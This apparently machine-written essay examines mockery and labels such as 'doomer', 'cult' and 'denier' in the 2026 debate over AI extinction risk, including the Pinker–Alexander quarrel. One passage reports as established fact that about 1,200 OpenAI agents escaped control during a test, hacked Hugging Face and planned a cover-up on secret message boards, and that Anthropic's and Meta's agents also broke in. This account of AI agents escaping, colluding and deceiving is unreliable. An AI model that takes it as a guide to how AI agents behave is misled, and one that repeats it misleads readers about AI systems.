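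The charge against the whole industry was still current in September 2026. Nathalie Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, wrote of "billionaire believers", with Elon Musk as her main example, who want machines to replace human labour and a rich few to replace democracy. She uses "cult" for people trying to build superintelligence as fast as possible, whereas Andreessen uses it for people trying to stop it. She ridicules the beliefs as "bonkers", but she also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the word "cult". SpaceX sold shares to the public partly on the promise of superintelligence, and if such promises steer trillions of dollars and a good deal of public policy, voters ought to know what the people making them believe.

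### An attack, a resignation and a campaign

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police soon arrested a 20-year-old outside OpenAI's offices, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. He had called himself an "AI safetyist" in a podcast interview and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and his lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home appears in court* (2026) reported that in July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing. *Fortune* called the suspect "a 20-year-old AI doomer" in its headline for an Associated Press report by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026), *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman*, and other journalists use "doomer" for Amodei.

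On the day of the attack on Sam Altman's home, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" bear moral and legal responsibility for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, blamed a "billion-dollar ideology" and called the suspect a member of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI denied that he was a member. It said he had joined its public chat server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other involvement (The Decoder, *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction fears*, 2026).

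Safety advocates overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reported that PauseAI and a separate group, Stop AI, both did so. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction". The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, summarised a complaint by the policy writer Dean Ball that such condemnations read more like the disclaimer "this is not financial advice" than a sincere attempt to prevent violence. It also described an essay in which Jordan Shatal asked what moral framework lets people stop at writing op-eds if the threat really is extinction.

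One answer is that firebombs don't reduce the risk, because the company and its competitors carry on and the public turns against the cause. Yudkowsky wants a treaty that governments enforce, which no lone attacker can bring about. Andreessen faces a version of Shatal's question too, since he has called deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. If a reader of his manifesto attacked a regulator, he would be responsible by his own rule. American law uses a narrower standard, and generally treats speech as incitement only when the speaker intends imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to produce it. A movement's responsibility for its followers is a reason for its leaders to choose their words carefully, but it isn't evidence about what AI will do.

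On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, writing that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Musk called the affair a psy-op. Within days Amodei had published an essay asking the leading American companies to cooperate on slowing down, and both Altman and Musk had endorsed the idea. In *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, security experts told Hall that incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic.

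The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) gave a different account in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. He described Coxon as a "long-time AGI doomer" who had joined the laboratories and then chosen when to go public with the help of an EA network, though he allowed that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If Goertzel is right about the history, Coxon's fears did not come from something he saw at work, and his resignation is weaker evidence of what the laboratories know. The history would not affect Hubinger's agreement or any argument that Coxon gave.

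The Trump administration then attacked effective altruism by name. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, collected the attacks as of 15 September. The Defense Department had posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, traced the push for AI safety to an ideology he called "pretty dystopian". David Sacks, a Trump adviser, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Trump said "The whole thing is a hoax" about the fear of AI taking over.

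The claim about EA's influence is partly true. Scribner notes deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders, although Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. Without the label, the administration's position contains a more serious argument, that rules of the kind these groups want would let China overtake the United States. People can debate that by asking how much a given rule would slow American companies and whether China would accept a similar one.

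In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the campaign. Using keyword searches and help from AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts promoting the campaign, and sorted their posts into nine lines of attack. One was that EA is a "doomer cult", and another was that AI safety is tied to the "woke left". A third was an ordinary policy argument, that existing liability law could serve in place of new regulation. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups, including Andreessen's firm, though he also found active critics with no known industry ties and a few on the left.

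Johnston is not a neutral observer. He runs the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against what it sees as reckless conduct by AI companies. He also picked the accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so his figures can't be used to estimate what share of all critics have links to the industry. The spike is weak evidence of coordination, because a resignation post with 173 million views would have prompted critics to respond even if nobody had organised them. His findings do support the narrower claim that people with money at stake helped to spread the cult charge. Their financial interest is worth knowing about, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, just as a grant from an EA donor doesn't show that a safety researcher is wrong.

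Most Americans seem to share the worry to some degree. They could be wrong, but a belief this common is not peculiar to a Berkeley subculture. In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 adults, 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Together these groups made up 63% of all respondents and 60% of Trump voters. Only 22% saw a very small risk or none, according to Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Two weeks later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival.

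Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, cited the 63% as a sign that fear of AI had grown since the administration's campaign began. A single poll can't show that, because it has no earlier figure to compare with. The pollsters also did their interviews on 13–15 September, just as the attacks were starting and days after Coxon and Amodei had issued their warnings. Nor is the 63% comparable with the 73%, since Quinnipiac asked about concern and *Politico* about the size of the risk. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does have a baseline. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. But the two groups moved apart over three years, and the campaign against effective altruism was only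 a few weeks old.

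## Mockery aimed at people who doubt the risk

Safety advocates have names for their opponents too. "AI risk denier", modelled on "climate change denier", was appearing in memes by about 2023 and has stayed in use. In 2023, people who worried about AI also looked online for a counterpart to "doomer". Their suggestions included "foomers", "AI maniacs" and "Mary Sues" (after the fan-fiction heroine for whom everything goes right), but none of these caught on.

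Calling someone a "denier" implies that the evidence is overwhelming and that they refuse to look at it. The evidence for climate change is overwhelming, with an enormous number of measurements showing that the planet is warming. The evidence about AI existential risk consists mostly of arguments about systems nobody has built yet, along with a growing record of incidents. One person who objected to the word in 2023 put the AI evidence at about a hundred data points at most, against trillions for the climate. This person agreed that the risk was real but thought the comparison with climate change was too strong.

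Defenders of the word replied that they claimed only that AI poses a serious risk, not that doom is certain, so anyone who rules out the risk is the one making the confident claim. This is a good answer to someone as certain as Verdon, but not to a sceptic who puts the risk at 1%. A 1% chance of losing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, so she too has a reason to pay for safety research. Calling her a denier is inaccurate and may lose an ally.

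The American magazine *The Nation* used the word "deniers" in a headline on 14 September 2026, when it published Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026). The article's evidence was a series of incidents that summer. In July, some of OpenAI's agents escaped the company's control during a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Investigators later found that about 1,200 agents had taken part, planning the attack and an attempted cover-up on secret message boards they had built. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own agents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

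After that summer, it is hard to deny that AI agents can escape from a test, work together and break into other companies' systems. "Denier" fits someone who still calls this science fiction. But "AI risk" can also mean the risk of human extinction. The incidents make extinction easier to imagine, but they don't establish how likely it is.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, would be a denier in one sense but not the other. Four days before the headline appeared, Marcus (2026) wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real. He dismissed talk of extinction as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies", which is itself ridicule. Yet he also defended Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning about extinction, against people who lied about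 his career and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. He thought some of what Coxon said was true and some speculative.

### What accelerationists say about extinction

Critics have also applied the cult label to e/acc. Dodds reports in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* that one businessman called it "a cult" because of its us-versus-them rhetoric. Verdon has repeatedly called EA a "death cult".

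Some evidence supports the businessman's view. Verdon calls e/acc a "meta-religion", and in November 2023 supporters danced under giant banners reading "ACCELERATE OR DIE". Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer, told Dodds that building AI serves "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". But Malcolm Collins, who had hoped to ally with the accelerationists, found no conferences, meetings or foundations. People can easily leave a loose network on Twitter, so "cult" is a worse fit for e/acc than for the Berkeley community.

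A more serious charge is that accelerationists don't mind if AI replaces humanity. Andrew Critch, a safety researcher, said he thought many of them either don't believe in the threat of extinction "or think that it's okay". The charge is accurate for some of them. Dodds mentions that Verdon has said he is comfortable with the possibility that machines will replace biological humans, and in their notes of July 2022 the founders disclaim any special loyalty to biology. Pandey argues that such a replacement would be evolution, not extinction. The charge is unfair to Nick Davidov, an investor who supports e/acc because he thinks the wealth from faster progress will pay to repair the damage that progress does.

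Labels usually fail the third of the four questions, but this charge passes it. Suppose two people agree that there is a 10% chance of machines replacing us. If one would be content with that and the other wouldn't, the first person's advice to press ahead is of little use to the second. Voters can reasonably ask the people who build AI whether they would be content with replacement. They should ask carefully, though, since someone who likes the idea of machine descendants in a thousand years may be as horrified as anyone by a massacre. Verdon's comfort with replacement is not evidence that it will happen.

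Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called e/acc "a balm" for researchers who earn obscene amounts of money by automating other people's jobs, because it lets them feel like heroes. He may be right about its appeal, but that wouldn't make e/acc wrong.

### Bingo cards and lists of errors

Much of the mockery is lighter than this. A Twitter account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes, one of the few to adopt Yudkowsky's phrase, mixes jokes about the industry and its defenders with alarming news. Another form is the bingo card, an old internet joke in which each square contains something the other side often says. A card mocking risk sceptics might include "just unplug it" and "it's only maths", and players cross off squares as they listen to a debate.

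A list of common mistakes can be a rebuttal if it includes replies. The website Skeptical Science, for instance, lists common claims against climate science and answers each one with references. A bingo card lists the remarks without replies. The joke is that the remark was predictable, and it works equally well on good and bad arguments because people repeat both equally often. The card also tends to use the weakest version of an argument, such as "Just unplug it". The reasoning behind that phrase, that AI depends on power stations and chip factories which people control, deserves an answer.

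In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger with many rationalist readers, disputes the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to hype their products, distract from present harms or win rules that shut out rivals. He calls such plots "incredibly dumb" and argues that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power, compared with a median of 5% in 2023. He adds that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies.

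That last remark would be a sneer if it stood alone. The other two are evidence that the warnings are sincere, and anyone who thinks the warnings are a trick has to explain that evidence. The two remarks don't rule out a weaker suspicion, that a company can sincerely fear its product and still lobby for rules that suit it.

### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, expressed doubts about AI doom in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now* and has been a target since. Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019) quotes an attack on the book by Émile Torres, then a scholar of existential risk. Torres urged readers not to assume that Pinker's scholarship was reliable, and to comb it for "hidden — or perhaps intentionally concealed — errors". Checking the footnotes is good advice for any book, but suggesting that Pinker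 hid errors on purpose requires evidence of intent, which a mistaken footnote doesn't provide.

Not everyone on Torres's side liked the approach. On EA's main online forum, a commenter on *Critique of existential threats chapter in Enlightenment Now* praised Torres for tracing the sources of quotations that had lost their context, but thought the essay wasn't "charitable or warm enough to work as public communication". The commenter thought Pinker seemed to be mostly on their side and might be open to a more balanced discussion if it "started out on the right foot".

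Alexander once held a similar view. In a passage from his essay "Rule Thinkers In, Not Out", quoted on Pablo Stafforini's website under *Steven Pinker*, he teased people who said they had lost all respect for Pinker over AI. He told them that respect didn't matter, because Pinker was "a black box who occasionally spits out ideas" for readers to evaluate.

In 2022 Pinker argued with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson about whether larger models would keep getting cleverer. Some safety advocates who discussed *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* loved Pinker's books and were sad to find him unfamiliar with the basic ideas of AI safety. One of these was instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system a reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Pinker had instead described the worry as fear of an AI with an "alpha-male lust for domination".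 The advocates' criticism was stern, but he could have answered it by discussing the idea.

Pinker could be harsh too. In March 2023 he exchanged emails with the writer Richard Hanania, who published them. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania called Pinker one of "the smartest anti-doomers alive". Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) reprinted one paragraph from the exchange.

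Pinker argues that people who worry about AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another", so that their ignorance compounds with each one. If a forecast needs five things to be true, and each has a 70% chance given the ones before, the whole forecast has about a 17% chance. With ten such steps, the chance falls below 3%. Safety advocates can reply that 17% is still alarming, and that disaster may have more than one route. Three independent routes at 17% each would give a combined chance of about 42%. They can add that a critic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

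The rest is ridicule. Pinker says the discussions are cut off from every source of knowledge outside "the theater of the imagination", and that parts of EA "jumped the shark" when they moved on from malaria to filling the galaxy with digital minds. He calls the mistake an occupational hazard of belonging to a community that "distinguishes itself by raw brainpower". The argument about compounding doesn't depend on these remarks, and they don't help a reader assess it.

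The quarrel began on 20 September 2026, when Alexander responded to some of Pinker's social media posts by challenging him to a public debate. Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous". He accused Pinker of saying, or boosting others who said, that safety advocates fear AI only because they are male, and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

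Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the debate in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He called such events "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", saying they reduce a complicated issue to two sides and reward zingers. He apologised for any inadvertent offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had never called him names. But he stood by his claim that most doomer scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips. He asked Alexander not to confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person.

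That distinction is right, and "preposterous" is a fair enough description of a scenario when it comes with reasons. He follows the distinction less well in his 2023 paragraph, where he explains the error by the kind of people who make it.

Alexander replied on 6 October in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026). He conceded that live debates are "bad for truth-seeking", but said he hadn't wanted one for that purpose. It would satisfy him to read Pinker's words aloud on a stage, ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence and watch Pinker squirm. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said he would answer Pinker's four arguments out of obligation before getting to the matter of honour.

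Pinker's first argument was that doomers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing until it becomes omniscience. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that this is all his argument requires. Across generations, the models that are best at translation are also best at writing sonnets and forecasting politics, often without special training in each. He granted that progress will level off eventually, but saw no reason for it to stop just short of human ability.

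He also reviewed Pinker's past predictions. In 2022 Pinker had guessed that bigger models would still struggle, as GPT-3 did, with sums as easy as adding one trophy to two, but GPT-4 could do that sum. In 2023 he had doubted that ChatGPT would "improve exponentially". By October 2026 an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids.

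These failed predictions are a reason to give less weight to Pinker's hunches about what AI won't manage, but they don't answer his point about experiments. A system that is brilliant at mathematics, which needs no laboratory, may still have to wait weeks for a cell culture to grow. The squirming has no bearing on either point, and the charge of dishonour is about Pinker's conduct. If he did boost sneers about people's private lives, those people have a fair complaint against him, but it doesn't depend on whether AI is dangerous.

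Pinker responded on 23 November with a 52-minute read whose first heading was "Really? Really?" He opened with the ending of "AI 2027", a scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He then quoted Tom Lehrer's 1959 comic song about nuclear war, "We will all go together when we go". The song makes the scenario sound silly, though the war Lehrer joked about was a real possibility.

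Pinker's next point can be tested, because the scenario gave 2027 as the single most likely year, which was then about six weeks away. As he acknowledged, its median dates were somewhat later, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the forecast without refuting it. He also noted that Alexander puts the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three.

Alexander and Pinker were closer than their tone implied. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire written in the novelist's voice, Robbins (2026) notes that both think AI is dangerous and should be regulated, and that neither wants to ban it, although Alexander would apparently ban minds smarter than ours if alignment research falls short. Robbins also identifies a real disagreement. Pinker thinks we have some protection because AI relies on chips and electricity that people produce, while Alexander expects people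 to hand over control themselves. This is a serious version of the dispute over whether we could "just unplug it". Evidence about how much authority companies are already giving their AI agents would help to settle it.

Robbins quotes Pinker calling Alexander's odds "moods with decimal points" and concern for the suffering of machines "depraved". The first criticism is partly fair, because there is no record of past extinctions by AI from which to derive a figure like 25%. But "negligible" is also an estimate, and no such record supports it either. Robbins concludes that the public "sees a frightened man and a calm man" and has little idea what they are arguing about.

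### Whether mockery works

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on "doomer" or "AI risk denier". The nearest evidence is about other labels and other subjects.

In 2016 the psychologist Michael Wood published two online experiments on whether calling a claim a conspiracy theory makes people believe it less. In the first, 150 people judged claims labelled either "conspiracy theories" or "ideas". In the second, 802 people read an invented news story about a political scandal, which described the accusations either as a conspiracy theory or as allegations of corruption. The label made no detectable difference in either experiment. Karen Douglas and colleagues reported in 2022 that people tend to use the label for claims they already disbelieve, which would help explain why it changes so few minds. "Doomer" may well work the same way, though it describes a person rather than a claim.

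Open ridicule may be more persuasive. Also in 2016, Gábor Orosz and colleagues randomly assigned 813 Hungarians to hear different responses to well-known conspiracy theories. Rational counterarguments and ridicule of the believers both reduced belief, but an appeal to empathise with the people the theories blamed had no effect. This is the best experimental support for mocking back. But the researchers chose beliefs they had good reason to think false, and the believers had no chance to reply. In the argument about AI, experts disagree about which side is wrong, and both sides can answer ridicule with ridicule.

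Ridicule also affects people who are only watching. In "Jeer Pressure" (2000), Leslie Janes and James Olson showed students videotapes of a person making fun of someone else, making fun of himself, or telling jokes with no target. They reported that students who had watched someone else being ridiculed conformed more to other people's opinions and were more afraid of failing. If this carries over to an AI laboratory, a junior researcher who hears colleagues laugh at doomers will keep her worries to herself, and she may also hide her doubts at a Berkeley party where people laugh at deniers. In both places, the mockers will then overestimate how many people agree with them.

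The closest experiment to this subject, published by Ashley Anderson and colleagues in 2014, tested how rude comments affect views of a new technology's risks. They had 1,183 Americans read the same blog post about nanosilver, a material with possible benefits and dangers, followed by either polite or rude comments. The rude comments made readers disagree more about how risky the technology was, depending partly on whether they had supported it beforehand. Insults can apparently harden opinion about a technology most people know little about, even when they add no information.

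A simple experiment could test whether these labels change how convincing people find an argument. Researchers could give several thousand people the same article by a computer scientist worried about AI, describe the author to half of them as "an AI doomer", and ask everyone how convincing the arguments were. They could repeat the test with a sceptical article, describing its author to half the readers as an "AI risk denier".

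People who favour mocking back can argue that it gets attention. Alexander's challenge brought him many offers from podcasters and debating societies, and it drew a very long statement of Pinker's reasoning. They can also argue that mockery discourages bad arguments. An investor who expects to be laughed at for comparing AI to a toaster might look up the standard reply first.

Mockery deters good arguments as well as bad ones, especially from people with little standing. A billionaire can ignore a meme, but a graduate student who has found a real flaw in the case for AI risk may decide not to publish it. Safety advocates would then lose a correction they needed. They also have practical reasons not to mock sceptics such as Marcus and Pinker, who accept that AI is dangerous in other ways. Both men might support a law requiring companies to test their agents safely without first changing their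 minds about extinction.
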